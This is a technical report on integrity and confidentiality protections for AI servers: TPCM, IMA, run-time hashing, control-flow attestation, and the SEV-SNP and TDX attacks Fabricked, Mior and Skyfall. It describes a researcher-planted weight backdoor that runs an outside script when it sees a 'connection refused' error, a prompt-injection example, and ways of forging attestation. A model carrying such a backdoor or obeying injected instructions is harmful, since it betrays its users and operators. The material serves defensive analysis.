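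Li and colleagues report high performance for their design, and Liu and colleagues report high security and low cost. Both abstracts describe these benefits only in general terms, so a buyer has little basis for comparing the options.

### How far the design is new

Compared with a TPM on its own, the TPCM is a substantial change, because it can keep the processor from running altered firmware.

Many servers already combine a TPM with secure boot, however. The useful comparison is therefore with both mechanisms:

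| What the attacker does | Measured boot with a TPM | Secure boot | TPCM with an up-to-date list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the BIOS | Records the change if the first code is intact | Blocks it if the processor checks the BIOS signature | Blocks it |
| Installs an old, signed boot loader | Records it | Runs it until someone revokes it | Blocks it |
| Exploits a flaw in the genuine BIOS while it runs | Usually records nothing unusual | Does not detect it | Does not detect it at start-up |

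The TPCM's clearest advantage is in blocking old programs that still have valid signatures. It accepts only programs on an approved list, so an administrator can block an old boot loader by removing it from the list, without revoking a certificate or waiting for Microsoft.

Starting before the main processor is less distinctive. Google's Titan chip holds a server in reset until it has checked the boot firmware's signature. NVIDIA puts separate security chips beside the CPU's firmware and the BMC in its AI servers. Caliptra can authorize firmware before the surrounding chip loads it. All three do more than the passive TPM that Shen and colleagues use for comparison.

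Trusted Computing 3.0 differs more in scope. Titan and similar controllers mainly protect firmware, whereas the TPCM and TSB also apply the owner's policy to programs after the operating system starts. China has also written the arrangement into a national standard, so different manufacturers can build to the same requirements.

Even so, Chinese suppliers offer the supposed generations side by side. Hygon includes a TPM and a TPCM in the same processor, and a Phytium white paper presents one scheme based on the TPM and another based on the TPCM. Huawei supports the TPM, TCM and TPCM on the same BMC hardware. Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing* lists Trusted Computing 3.0 among several technologies that customers can choose. The generations look more like a range of options than a sequence in which each replaces the last.

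### A powerful controller is also a target

A controller that can read the main server's memory and cut its power is very useful to an attacker. The BMC flaws that NVIDIA's researchers and runZero found are a reason for concern.

These findings do not show that Huawei's BMC has the same flaws. But according to Huawei's own security document, an intruder with administrator rights on the BMC could misuse the entire server to eavesdrop, tamper with the host or attack other machines.

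The separate trusted core should limit this danger. An intruder who breaks into the management software would control the service core but not the TPCM, which could still detect an altered BIOS. The protection depends on what the two cores share. If the service core relays the IPMI messages between the host and the TPCM, for example, the intruder might be able to replace a bad hash with an approved one. The alliance requires a secure channel for these messages but leaves much of its design to manufacturers.

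The management centre is another target. An attacker who controls it could add a malicious program to every server's approved list at once, or remove legitimate programs and stop the servers from working.

An ordinary mistake could have the same effect. If the centre fails to distribute a new reference value before a BIOS update, a strict TPCM policy may keep the processor from starting. This is worse than with a TPM, where a similar mistake can lock the disk.

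The controller's access to memory also matters to customers who rent servers. Confidential computing is designed to protect a customer's data even from someone who controls the BMC, whereas Trusted Computing 3.0 gives the protection component, which may be part of the BMC, access to the main server's memory. This access helps the server's owner find intruders, but it does not protect a customer's model weights from an owner who misuses it. For that, the customer would need separate memory encryption with keys that the controller cannot obtain.

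### Independent evaluation

Most of the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the design. Huawei and Phytium helped write the alliance's specification. Huang, the first author of the 2025 study, works partly for a company that helped draft the national standard, and Liu and colleagues all work for a chip company.

One outside evaluation covers the software that Huawei's design depends on. The sec-certs database of security certificates lists a Dutch certificate for version 3.03.00.21 of Huawei's BMC firmware, valid from November 2022 to November 2027. The evaluators used the Common Criteria, an international scheme that grades how thoroughly a product has been tested and reviewed. Huawei sought level 4 of 7, with an added requirement for fixing flaws.

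The evaluation covered the BMC's login system, encrypted connections, secure start-up and firmware updates. The listed functions do not include the TPCM, and the main server was outside the scope. The evaluators assumed that attackers had no physical access, administrators were trustworthy and the management network was separate from other traffic.

The certified configuration excludes IPMI as a management interface because its security algorithms are limited. The certificate provides no assurance about the internal messages between the host and the TPCM, though the exclusion does not mean that those messages are insecure.

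Huawei's *Hardware RoT* reports further Common Criteria certificates for parts of the processor's start-up firmware and its security module. Huawei also says its Trusted Computing 3.0 solution has an "enhanced-level" certification at the highest security level, but does not name the issuer. No independent laboratory appears to have published tests of whether the TPCM withstands an attack from the BMC's service core.

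## Checking a system while it runs

A boot measurement records what a server loaded, but the server may then run for months, and the contents of its memory can change in that time. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, altered a model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA system, and the model began to give different answers.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

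Scripps News describes two of the altered answers. In one, the model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a user asked about chest pain and the model advised staying at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign that anything was wrong.

The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings on the server must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

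These conditions are realistic. The BMC flaws that researchers disclosed in summer 2026 give attackers one way in. As for the settings, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that two research teams separately took full control of a computer's main memory by flipping bits in the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards. Their attacks worked only when the IOMMU, which restricts devices' access to memory, was switched off, and Schneier notes that this is the default BIOS setting.

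NVIDIA replied that it had found nothing in Eclypsium's scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the work for CNN, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as others that use *direct memory access*, in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the CPU. He saw no reason to doubt the results. The demonstration added evidence of what this familiar method can do to a model's answers.

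A small change could lead a model to write code that checks certificates less strictly or relies on an unsafe software package, according to an Eclypsium report quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026). Every program that included the code would then have the same weakness. This would be less obvious than dangerous medical advice from a model, which may attract attention.

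Remote attestation would probably not reveal such a change. NVIDIA explains that a confidential workload is typically attested once, at start-up, and a later report would contain the same boot measurements. Eclypsium's own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), likewise describes the attack as invisible to traditional security controls.

The best defence is to prevent the change by turning on the IOMMU or encrypting memory. If prevention fails, the operator needs a way to examine the running system.

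### Hashing files as programs open them

Linux can continue the measurement record after start-up with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* describes a list of hashes of the programs and other sensitive files that a system loads while it runs. The administrator writes rules that specify which files IMA covers.

The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* lists three functions: measurement, appraisal and audit. Measurement works much like measured boot:

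1. IMA hashes TPM registers 0 to 9 together and makes the result, the *boot aggregate*, the first entry in its log.
2. When a program opens a file that the rules cover, IMA hashes the file before the program can use it.
3. IMA adds the hash to its log and typically extends register 10 with it.
4. When a verifier asks for a report, the TPM signs register 10, and the verifier replays the log to check it.

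The boot aggregate links the two records. If an intruder replaced the boot loader, both the value in register 4 and the first entry in IMA's log would be different.

Measurement only records files, so a separate verifier must check the log. Appraisal happens on the machine itself, where IMA checks a file against an approved hash or signature and can refuse access if it does not match. Audit adds file hashes to the system's ordinary audit records.

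Programs rarely open files in the same order twice, so the final value of register 10 is hard to predict. This makes the register a poor choice for sealing a disk key. A verifier can still use the log, but it needs a reference value for every file listed there, and each software update changes many of these values.

IMA can protect a model's weights up to the moment the server loads them. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* shows why this is useful. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos planted a hidden behaviour in an eight-billion-parameter model by changing ten neurons. The model worked normally as a coding agent for three turns. When a server then returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. Someone inspecting the weights would struggle to find such a small change, but it would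 completely alter the file's hash.

IMA offers much less protection after a file is loaded. It hashes files, so it wouldn't detect a change to the copy in memory, such as the one made in the Eclypsium attack. IMA is also part of the kernel, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can stop it from recording anything new. But the intruder can't remove hashes already in register 10, so evidence of the break-in may survive if it involved a file that IMA had measured.

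### Hashing the kernel's memory

The Trusted Software Base (TSB) in China's Trusted Computing 3.0 is meant to check memory as well as files. The most specific description of its run-time hashing comes from *从跟随到定义，可信计算3.0主动免疫领跑国际AI安全* (2026), a promotional article on china.com whose title says that Trusted Computing 3.0 leads the world in AI security. According to the article, the TSB repeatedly computes SM3 hashes of three things and compares them with stored values:

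- the kernel's code
- the system-call table, which lists where the kernel should jump when a program asks it to open a file, send data or do other work
- process control blocks, the kernel's records of each running program.

An intruder who wants to hide a file can change an entry in the system-call table so that requests to list files go to malicious code first. The table should stay the same after start-up, so hashing it is a good way to detect such a change.

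The other two are harder. Linux sometimes changes its own code legitimately, for example when an administrator installs a security fix without restarting. The checker must account for these changes or it will raise false alarms. A process control block changes constantly as the program runs and waits, so only its stable parts can have a reference value.

The article claims that the next measurement cycle is certain to reveal a hijacked kernel thread or an altered system call. This is true only if the change affects something the TSB hashes and is still present at the next check. If an intruder restores the original system call table before that check, the hash will be correct. The article does not give the length of a cycle, so a buyer cannot tell how much time an intruder would have.

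Where the checker runs also matters. An intruder who takes over the kernel can interfere with a checker inside the operating system, while a separate controller that can read the host's memory is itself a target.

NVIDIA faces this problem with its monitoring software, DOCA Argus, which uses the DPU to detect threats on a running server. The company says detection is up to 1,000 times faster than with comparable software-only methods, but the actual delay can't be worked out from that ratio alone. The DPU is also one of the two components through which Eclypsium's attacker could enter.

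### Lists of approved programs

The TSB also blocks programs that are not on its approved list, and IMA's appraisal function can enforce a similar rule.

AI servers are hard to check because much of their software is written in Python, and Python scripts run inside another program, the interpreter. If the list covers only the interpreter, an attacker can give it a malicious script and the check will pass. The list therefore has to cover scripts too, including those typed or piped directly into the interpreter and never saved as a file.

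Coding agents make this harder still, because they write new scripts and run them. A strict list would stop them from working. An operator can instead confine the agents' scripts to a separate virtual machine with few permissions, and keep the strict list for the rest of the server.

### How long it takes to check the weights

A model's weights normally stay the same while it answers questions, so they can have a reference value even though they are data. The difficulty is their size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up

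70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB

Suppose that a checker can hash 2 GB per second. This speed is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the hardware and the hash function. A full check then takes

140 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 70 seconds

If the checker starts again as soon as it finishes, it reads each weight once every 70 seconds. An attacker who changes a weight just after the checker has read it can use the altered model for almost 70 seconds, then put the old value back before the next read so that the hash is always correct.

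More generally, let P be the time between two readings of the same weight and D the time for which the change lasts. If D is shorter than P and the attacker picks a random moment, then

chance of missing the change = 1 − D/P

For a change that lasts 30 seconds, this gives:

| Checking schedule | Time between readings | Chance of missing the change |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, at 20 GB per second | 7 seconds | 0% |
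| Continuous, at 2 GB per second | 70 seconds | 57% |
| Once an hour | 3,600 seconds | 99% |

An attacker who can observe the checker can do better than these odds by choosing the moment.

Even a permanent change takes time to detect. If the checker computes one hash over all the weights, it gets a result only at the end of each pass. A change to the first weight, made just after the checker has read it, is not detected until the end of the following pass, almost 140 seconds later. Dividing the weights into blocks with separate reference values cuts this delay to about 70 seconds.

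Checking only a sample saves time but can easily miss a small change. At the assumed speed, hashing a random 1% of the blocks takes 0.7 seconds and has a 1% chance of including any particular altered block. Hashing 100 such samples takes as much work as a full pass but has only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of catching a lasting change to one block. Missing one block can matter a great deal. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the single bit flip that ruined a model's accuracy was in a weight's exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale.

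Checking the weights in memory also poses practical problems. A model of this size is often spread across several GPUs, and reading its weights uses hardware capacity that the model needs to run. The software may also rearrange or compress the weights when it loads them, so the operator needs reference values for the version in memory as well as for the file. The checker must also be protected from the attacker, because someone who can rewrite the weights may be able to rewrite the checker too.

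### Following a program's path

An attacker can take over a program without changing its code. When a program calls a function, it stores a *return address* in memory, which is the location where it will resume after the function finishes. An attacker who overwrites this address can make the program run pieces of its own code in an order its developers never intended.

*Control-flow attestation* is designed to detect this. The verifier prepares a map of the jumps the program may make. As the program runs, a tracing tool records its jumps and sends them to the verifier, which looks for any not on the map.

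Most systems of this kind cover only the CPU. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents the first that covers CPU and GPU programs together. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a separate record for each would overwhelm its memory. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called *warps*, in which all the active threads execute the same instruction. WarpGuard therefore makes one record per warp, which cuts the number of records by a factor of up to 32. If the threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another and WarpGuard records each of them.

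WarpGuard's design also covers the point where the CPU hands work to the GPU. An attacker might leave every program intact but make the CPU start the wrong one. In the researchers' example, a robot should run an obstacle detector but instead runs another approved model, which reports no obstacle in most cases. To catch this, the verifier has a list of the GPU programs and settings allowed at each point in the CPU program.

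In a test, the researchers reproduced an earlier attack that overwrote a return address on a GPU, causing it to run a function that added 10 instead of 1 to a number. The function was part of the genuine program, but the jump to it was not on the map, so the verifier detected it. The test was somewhat artificial because the researchers had to add an unused call to the function for their tool to trace it.

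#### What tracing costs

The team measured the slowdown on eight AI models for tasks such as recognizing objects in images. It compared tracing each function with tracing each *basic block*, a short run of instructions with no branches inside it:

| Level of tracing | Slowdown across the eight models | Speed of the image classifier ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Each function | 1.9 to 6.9 times | 82.1 queries per second |
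| Each basic block | 15.5 to 120 times | 20.5 queries per second |

Lindenmeier and colleagues consider the function-level speeds suitable for small embedded devices. In a data centre, similar slowdowns would mean buying two to seven times as many GPUs for the same output, which few operators would accept. Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code. Some CPUs have built-in tracing that adds less than 5% overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

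#### What WarpGuard leaves out

WarpGuard is an early prototype. It collects the CPU's jumps but does not yet check them, and a person has to compare the GPU launches with the list by hand. The team tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with 8 GB of memory for robots and similar devices. The method needs a map prepared in advance, so it cannot easily cover the GPU code that AI frameworks such as PyTorch sometimes generate while running.

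The trace records are in ordinary GPU memory, so an attacker who takes over a GPU program could erase them before the CPU reads them. Sending the records more often leaves less time for this. WarpGuard also trusts the operating system and the GPU drivers, which an attacker with control of the DPU might be able to change.

Even a finished version would probably miss the kind of change Eclypsium made. If someone alters one of a neural network's weights, the GPU multiplies by a different number but usually follows the same path through the code.

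### Changes that have no reference value

These methods all compare something with a value or a map that someone approved beforehand. For much of what happens on an AI server, no such standard exists:

| What might change | What to compare it with | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A program file | Hash of the approved file | IMA or a list of approved programs |
| Kernel code in memory | Hash, updated after legitimate changes | Periodic hashing |
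| Weights in memory | Hash of the weights as loaded | Full or sampled hashing |
| The path through genuine code | Map of permitted jumps | Control-flow attestation |
| Prompts, web pages and conversation history | Nothing fixed | Rules on what the model may do |
| The model's answers | Nothing fixed, except for test questions | Regular tests with known answers |

Test questions could reveal a broad change in a model's behaviour, such as a sudden loss of accuracy. They are much less likely to reveal a backdoor like the one Papailiopoulos planted, which stays inactive until a particular error message appears.

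#### Claims about AI-driven attacks

The article on china.com argues that AI can now carry out attacks within hours or even minutes, and that Trusted Computing 3.0 can stop them. It says the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) could end any attack by cutting the power or erasing storage, and that even an AI attacker with full rights on the operating system could not get around it.

Some of this is plausible. If an AI agent alters the kernel, the hash changes just as it would if a person did it. A controller that starts before the processor and has its own hardware is also harder to disable from the operating system. But these advantages apply against any intruder, not only an AI. The controller also has to detect an attack before it can respond, and cutting the power does not bring back weights the attacker has already copied. If AI does make attacks faster, the length of the measurement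 cycle matters more. The article includes no test against an AI attacker.

#### Claims about prompt injection

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The program, the kernel and the weights stay the same, so every hash still matches its reference value. The malicious text has no reference value to check against, because an AI system is built to read text that nobody has approved in advance.

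*从跟随到定义，可信计算3.0主动免疫领跑国际AI安全* claims that the TSB can block prompt injection directly. The method it describes is access control. The TSB checks who is acting, on what, with which operation and in what circumstances, and applies a policy to the tools that an AI agent uses. This can limit the damage from an injected prompt. For example, if the policy forbids an agent to read the file that holds a server's passwords, the agent cannot read it, even if a web page contains instructions to do so.

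That blocks a forbidden action, but the injection has still succeeded, and the attacker can ask for something the policy allows. Suppose an agent may read a company's contracts and email customers. An attacker who is also a customer could send the agent a hidden instruction to reply with another customer's contract. Reading the contract and sending the reply are both permitted, so a policy that checks each action separately would allow them.

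## Confidential virtual machines: hardware isolation in the CPU

Linux's IMA and the Chinese TPCM help a server's owner notice an intruder, but they do not protect a customer from the owner. A *confidential virtual machine* is meant to provide that protection. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, stops the hypervisor from changing it, and signs a report on the software the virtual machine started with.

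The main commercial designs are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization–Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports that cloud companies already offer both.

### How the processor keeps the host out

Each confidential virtual machine has its own memory encryption key. The processor encrypts data when writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only encrypted data.

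Encryption alone is not enough, because the hypervisor also controls which physical page of memory each of a virtual machine's addresses maps to. AMD's first version, SEV, did not remove this control. If a virtual machine runs a web server and someone requests a public file, a malicious hypervisor could swap the page that holds the file for one that holds a private key. The virtual machine would then decrypt the key and send it out. Researchers used this kind of swap to extract a virtual machine's entire memory.

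In SEV-SNP, the hardware checks a *Reverse Map Table* (RMP) and blocks a hypervisor that tries to write to a customer's page or move it to the wrong address. The table has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page, recording which machine owns the page, the address where it belongs, and what each party may do with it.

Intel gives this job to the *TDX module*, an Intel-signed program that runs on the main processor cores in a mode the hypervisor cannot enter. The hypervisor has to call the module to add or remove a page, and the module records which virtual machine each page belongs to.

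| Task | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Managing protected machines | Firmware on a separate security processor | TDX module on the main cores |
| Encrypting memory | One key per virtual machine | One key per virtual machine |
| Recording page ownership | Reverse Map Table | Tables that the TDX module maintains |
| Measuring the initial software | Security processor | TDX module |
| Signing the report | Security processor | A separate protected program from Intel |

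Arm's counterpart is the Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), which protects what Arm calls realm virtual machines from the hypervisor, the host operating system and other tenants (Bertschi, Sridhara and colleagues, *DevLore*, 2024). In China, Hygon's processors have a similar feature, China Secure Virtualization, which encrypts memory with the national SM4 algorithm. Huawei has developed a version for its Kunpeng processors.

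### One machine from creation to attestation

Suppose that an AI company wants to run its model on a rented AMD server. AMD's security processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), does most of the sensitive work:

| Step | Who performs it | Must the customer trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start first, prepare the memory and wake the main processor | PSP | Yes |
| 2. Set up the remaining hardware | UEFI firmware | No |
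| 3. Ask for SEV-SNP to be switched on | Hypervisor | No |
| 4. Fill in the Reverse Map Table | PSP | Yes |
| 5. Request a new virtual machine and hand over its initial contents | Hypervisor | No |
| 6. Create the memory key, then encrypt and hash those contents | PSP | Yes |
| 7. Run the virtual machine and request a report | The company's own software | Yes |
| 8. Carry the encrypted request to the PSP and the reply back | Hypervisor | No |
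| 9. Sign the report | PSP | Yes |

The company's verifier then checks the report and releases the key to the weights. The report contains the *launch measurement* (the hash from step 6), firmware versions, and a value chosen by the virtual machine, such as a hash of the verifier's nonce and a public key.

The customer has to trust the processor hardware, its microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor), the PSP's firmware and the virtual machine's own contents. The verifier needs no reference values for the host's UEFI firmware, boot loader or kernel, which makes verification much simpler than with measured boot. But the launch measurement covers only what is in memory when the virtual machine starts. Programs it later loads from disk have to be measured separately, for example by measured boot inside the virtual machine.

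The PSP keeps each machine's launch measurement and settings in a protected page of main memory called the *guest context page*. One setting controls debug mode, in which the PSP will decrypt the machine's memory for the hypervisor. Developers need this for testing, but on a production machine it would expose the data the encryption is meant to protect. The attestation report therefore shows whether debug mode was on, and a careful verifier rejects any machine with it enabled.

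### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Protected memory can have three properties:

- *Confidentiality* means that nobody outside the virtual machine can learn what the memory contains.
- *Integrity* means that the machine never accepts data that someone else has altered.
- *Freshness* means that it always reads the latest value it wrote, and never an older one.

Encryption alone does not guarantee freshness, meaning that a read returns the latest data written. Suppose a virtual machine records that a user may download a model's weights, then changes the record to forbid it. An attacker who saved the old encrypted record could put it back at the same address, and it would decrypt correctly because the virtual machine itself wrote it.

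The table includes Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine:

| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Encryption | Cryptographic check | Cryptographic check |
| Scalable SGX, for servers | Encryption | Access control | Access control |
| TDX | Encryption | Access control, with an optional cryptographic check | Access control |
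| SEV-SNP | Encryption | Access control | Access control |

Access control stops a malicious hypervisor, which must write to memory through the processor, but not someone who tampers with the memory chips or the wires that lead to them. In September 2026, researchers exploited this gap with DDRop, a physical attack that works on all three of the newer systems by making the processor read old data, as SC Media reported in *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

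#### What encrypted memory still reveals

In SEV-SNP, writing the same data to the same address produces the same encrypted result, so a hypervisor that watches the encrypted memory can tell when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used visible encrypted data to recover neural networks' weights and users' inputs.

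The encryption also depends on the address, so identical data looks different when encrypted at different addresses. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) got around this in *Heracles* by having guest data encrypted again at locations they chose. They compared the encrypted results to recover encryption keys and passwords. Newer AMD processors have an optional feature, *ciphertext hiding*, that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted data.

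#### Why designers gave up freshness

A check value stored beside each block of data can reveal an alteration, but an attacker can restore an old block together with its old check value, and the two will match. To detect this, the processor needs to keep a counter for each block and change it with every write. The counters need protection too, and there are far too many to keep on the chip. The original SGX therefore arranged them in a tree. Each group of counters had its own counter one level up, and this continued up to a single root inside the processor.

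The cost grows with the memory. Take a tree in which every 64-byte node protects eight blocks of 64 bytes below it. The nodes take up

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the size of the protected data. The number of levels is the logarithm, to base 8, of the number of blocks, rounded up:

| Protected memory | Blocks of 64 bytes | Levels | Space for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 MB | 2²¹ | 7 | 18 MB |
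| 1 TB | 2³⁴ | 12 | 146 GB |

To check one read, the processor may have to fetch a node from every level of the tree, unless that node is already in its cache. Each write must also update the counters. As the memory grows, so does the tree, and the share of it that fits in the cache shrinks to almost none, so these extra fetches become more common.

The original SGX could do this because its first versions protected only about 128 MB of memory, while a confidential virtual machine may need hundreds of gigabytes. Intel and AMD chose speed and capacity, and they treat attacks that need physical access as outside their threat models. This is a reasonable trade-off for a customer who mainly worries about a dishonest administrator attacking through software. Memory freshness then depends entirely on the access controls being set up correctly.

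### Protecting the table before it exists

The Reverse Map Table is in main memory, and some of its entries protect the pages that hold the table. Until those entries are in place, nothing in the table stops the hypervisor from writing to it. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) call this a Catch-22 in *RMPocalypse*. AMD has the PSP fill in the table to solve this problem, but Schlüter and Shinde's attack showed that the set-up was still vulnerable. The attack affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three generations of AMD processor that supported SEV-SNP at the time.

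In 2026 the same research group at ETH Zurich published several more attacks on the PSP's work. These attacks exploit the *Infinity Fabric*, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between the cores, the PSP, the memory and attached devices. The fabric looks up each request's address in a set of routing rules and sends the request to either main memory or a device.

The PSP sets the rules for main memory before the main processor starts. The UEFI firmware sets the rules for devices, since it can identify the ones on the board. But SEV-SNP treats that firmware as untrusted, so a customer is supposed to be safe even if the cloud operator has rewritten it.

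#### Fabricked

Fabricked, which the group presented at USENIX Security 2026, depends on two weaknesses. The UEFI firmware is supposed to have the routing rules locked before the operating system starts, but the PSP did not check that they were locked. The fabric also applied the device rules to the PSP's requests first, even when those requests were intended for main memory.

An operator with altered UEFI firmware could leave the rules unlocked and add one that covered the Reverse Map Table. When the PSP tried to fill in the table, the fabric diverted and discarded the PSP's writes. The PSP finished without an error, and the server reported that SEV-SNP was on. The table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there.

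The hypervisor could then rewrite the guest context page, and Schlüter and colleagues used this in two ways. In one, they switched on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. Because the page is encrypted, they could only scramble the setting and check the result, and each try had an even chance of working. Over 1,006 runs, they needed an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds. They could then read and change all the virtual machine's memory, and it could not detect this.

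In the other test, the researchers forged attestation. They started a harmless virtual machine, copied its launch measurement, and put that value into the context page of a virtual machine with altered software. Every time, the PSP signed a report for the altered machine that described the harmless one.

Neither test required physical access or a flaw in the customer's software. The attacker did need control of the UEFI firmware, and many servers have a separate chip that rejects altered versions. This chip gives the customer little assurance, because SEV-SNP does not use it and the operator or board maker decides which firmware it accepts. The same would be true of a TPCM or Google's Titan.

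The group told AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, assigns the flaw the number CVE-2025-54510 and lists these fixes for server processors:

| Processors | Generation | Release of fix | Lowest fixed SNP firmware version in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 2 December 2025 | 29, plus a separate marker for the fix |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 15 December 2025 | 28 |
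| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

The researchers tested only a Zen 5 processor, and AMD mentions only "some Zen 5-based products" in its description, but it issued updates for all three generations. AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10. That score includes a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads a customer's memory.

The paper proposes that the PSP check the lock, or set it, before filling in the table. The PSP should also rebuild its own map of memory afterwards, in case someone changed the rules earlier.

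#### Mior

Locking down one route did not prevent further routing attacks. Mior, which the ETH Zurich group presented at ACM CCS in 2026, interferes with the routing again but sends the PSP's requests to a device that the attacker controls. *Mior* (2026) describes this as using a device as memory.

The difference matters because a processor can check whether a write has arrived by reading the value back, and the researchers believe that the PSP does this. They therefore redirected its writes to the memory of a graphics card, which returned the correct values when the PSP read them back. Setup again finished without an error, but part of the real table remained empty, including the entry that protects the table itself.

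The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the effects were the same as with Fabricked. The team switched on debugging in a protected machine in all 1,000 attempts, and in another test made a malicious machine's reports describe a harmless one. Ciphertext hiding did not help because the PSP decrypted the memory for the attacker.

An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the UEFI firmware, and a suitable device on the PCIe link. AI servers contain many such devices, so the last condition is not hard to meet. The team ran the attack on one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not test them.

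Mior became public in the second week of November 2026. The earlier fix for Fabricked, a separate flaw, does not address it. AMD lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. A customer's server therefore remains vulnerable until its maker releases the update and its operator installs it.

### A valid signature on a false report

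In both attacks the PSP ran AMD's genuine firmware and signed with a genuine key. Its reports were false because the cloud operator controlled where its reads and writes went. A TPM can also sign a false record, but it only stores what others send it. The PSP was supposed to check the facts directly, but had to do so through a network that the operator could reconfigure.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the same group, traces the problem to AMD's original fabric design, which assumed that a server's firmware and hypervisor were trusted. Confidential computing treats both as hostile but still lets them change how the fabric behaves. The fabric's settings are spread over dozens of components, which the researchers consider too many to test exhaustively.

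Two other attacks support this diagnosis. *BreakFAST* (2026) redirects the PSP's writes to the network that configures the chip's own components. Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* (2026) instead changes a setting so that the PSP ignores newer data in the main processor's caches and uses old values from memory. The result is a freshness failure caused by software alone. The attack needs only a malicious hypervisor, and the researchers confirmed it on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

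Intel's TDX has no equivalent of the PSP, so Staleus does not apply to it. It is harder to say whether something like Fabricked might. Intel uses signed modules and code inside the processor to check how the UEFI firmware has configured the machine, but it does not document these checks, and Schlüter and colleagues gave up trying to analyse them. Google's Project Zero found no weakness of this kind in its review, though it complained about the missing specifications and source code. AMD publishes much more, which made the attacks on its processors easier to find. The shorter list of attacks on TDX is therefore weak evidence that it is safer. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports critical flaws in TDX software among Intel's November advisories.

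### Leaks from a correctly configured machine

Two further attacks of 2026 work even when the Reverse Map Table is correct. *Skyfall*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, exploits data that the processor leaves in its cache. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state, then infers that state from the timing of instructions. The researchers recovered a disk encryption key this way, but they had altered the test machine to pause at the right moment. A real attacker would need another tool to step through the machine's instructions. AMD's microcode fix is also dated 12 August.

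In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues manipulate the stack pointer, which a program uses to find its return addresses and temporary data. A malicious host can change what a protected machine does by shifting this pointer at a chosen moment. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one faulty signature produced this way was enough to recover a private RSA key. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025.

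### What the customer can check

The firmware version in an attestation report is the customer's main defence against known flaws of this kind, because a verifier can refuse any server whose firmware is older than the fixed version. AMD's chips normally derive their signing key from both a secret in the chip and the firmware version, much as DICE does, so old firmware should not be able to sign as though it were new.

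This works only after the customer learns of the flaw, and the operator may learn of it first. Schlüter and colleagues point out that researchers normally warn those who must install a fix before the public, but in confidential computing the cloud provider who installs the fix is also the suspected attacker. They told only AMD and left the company to coordinate with everyone else. AMD released its first fix for Fabricked on 26 November 2025 and published its advisory four and a half months later. During that time, server makers and operators could install the update, but customers had no published reason to insist on it.

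## Extending protection and attestation to GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects a model only while the model is in the CPU's memory. To run the model, the virtual machine has to send the weights and prompts over the PCIe link to a GPU, which needs them in readable form. The CPU's encryption does not cover the GPU's memory, and on an ordinary server the host's administrators can read that memory over the same link. The GPU therefore needs its own keys and a way to keep the host out of its memory.

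Researchers could not build their early designs into NVIDIA's closed hardware, and one of these designs, Graviton (2018), ran only in emulation. NVIDIA then added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in its Blackwell GPUs (including the B200 and B300). The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, and that virtual machine has the privileges to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also controls the GPU, so attacks such as Fabricked threaten both.

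Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of how the mode works by studying an H100.

### Starting the security processors

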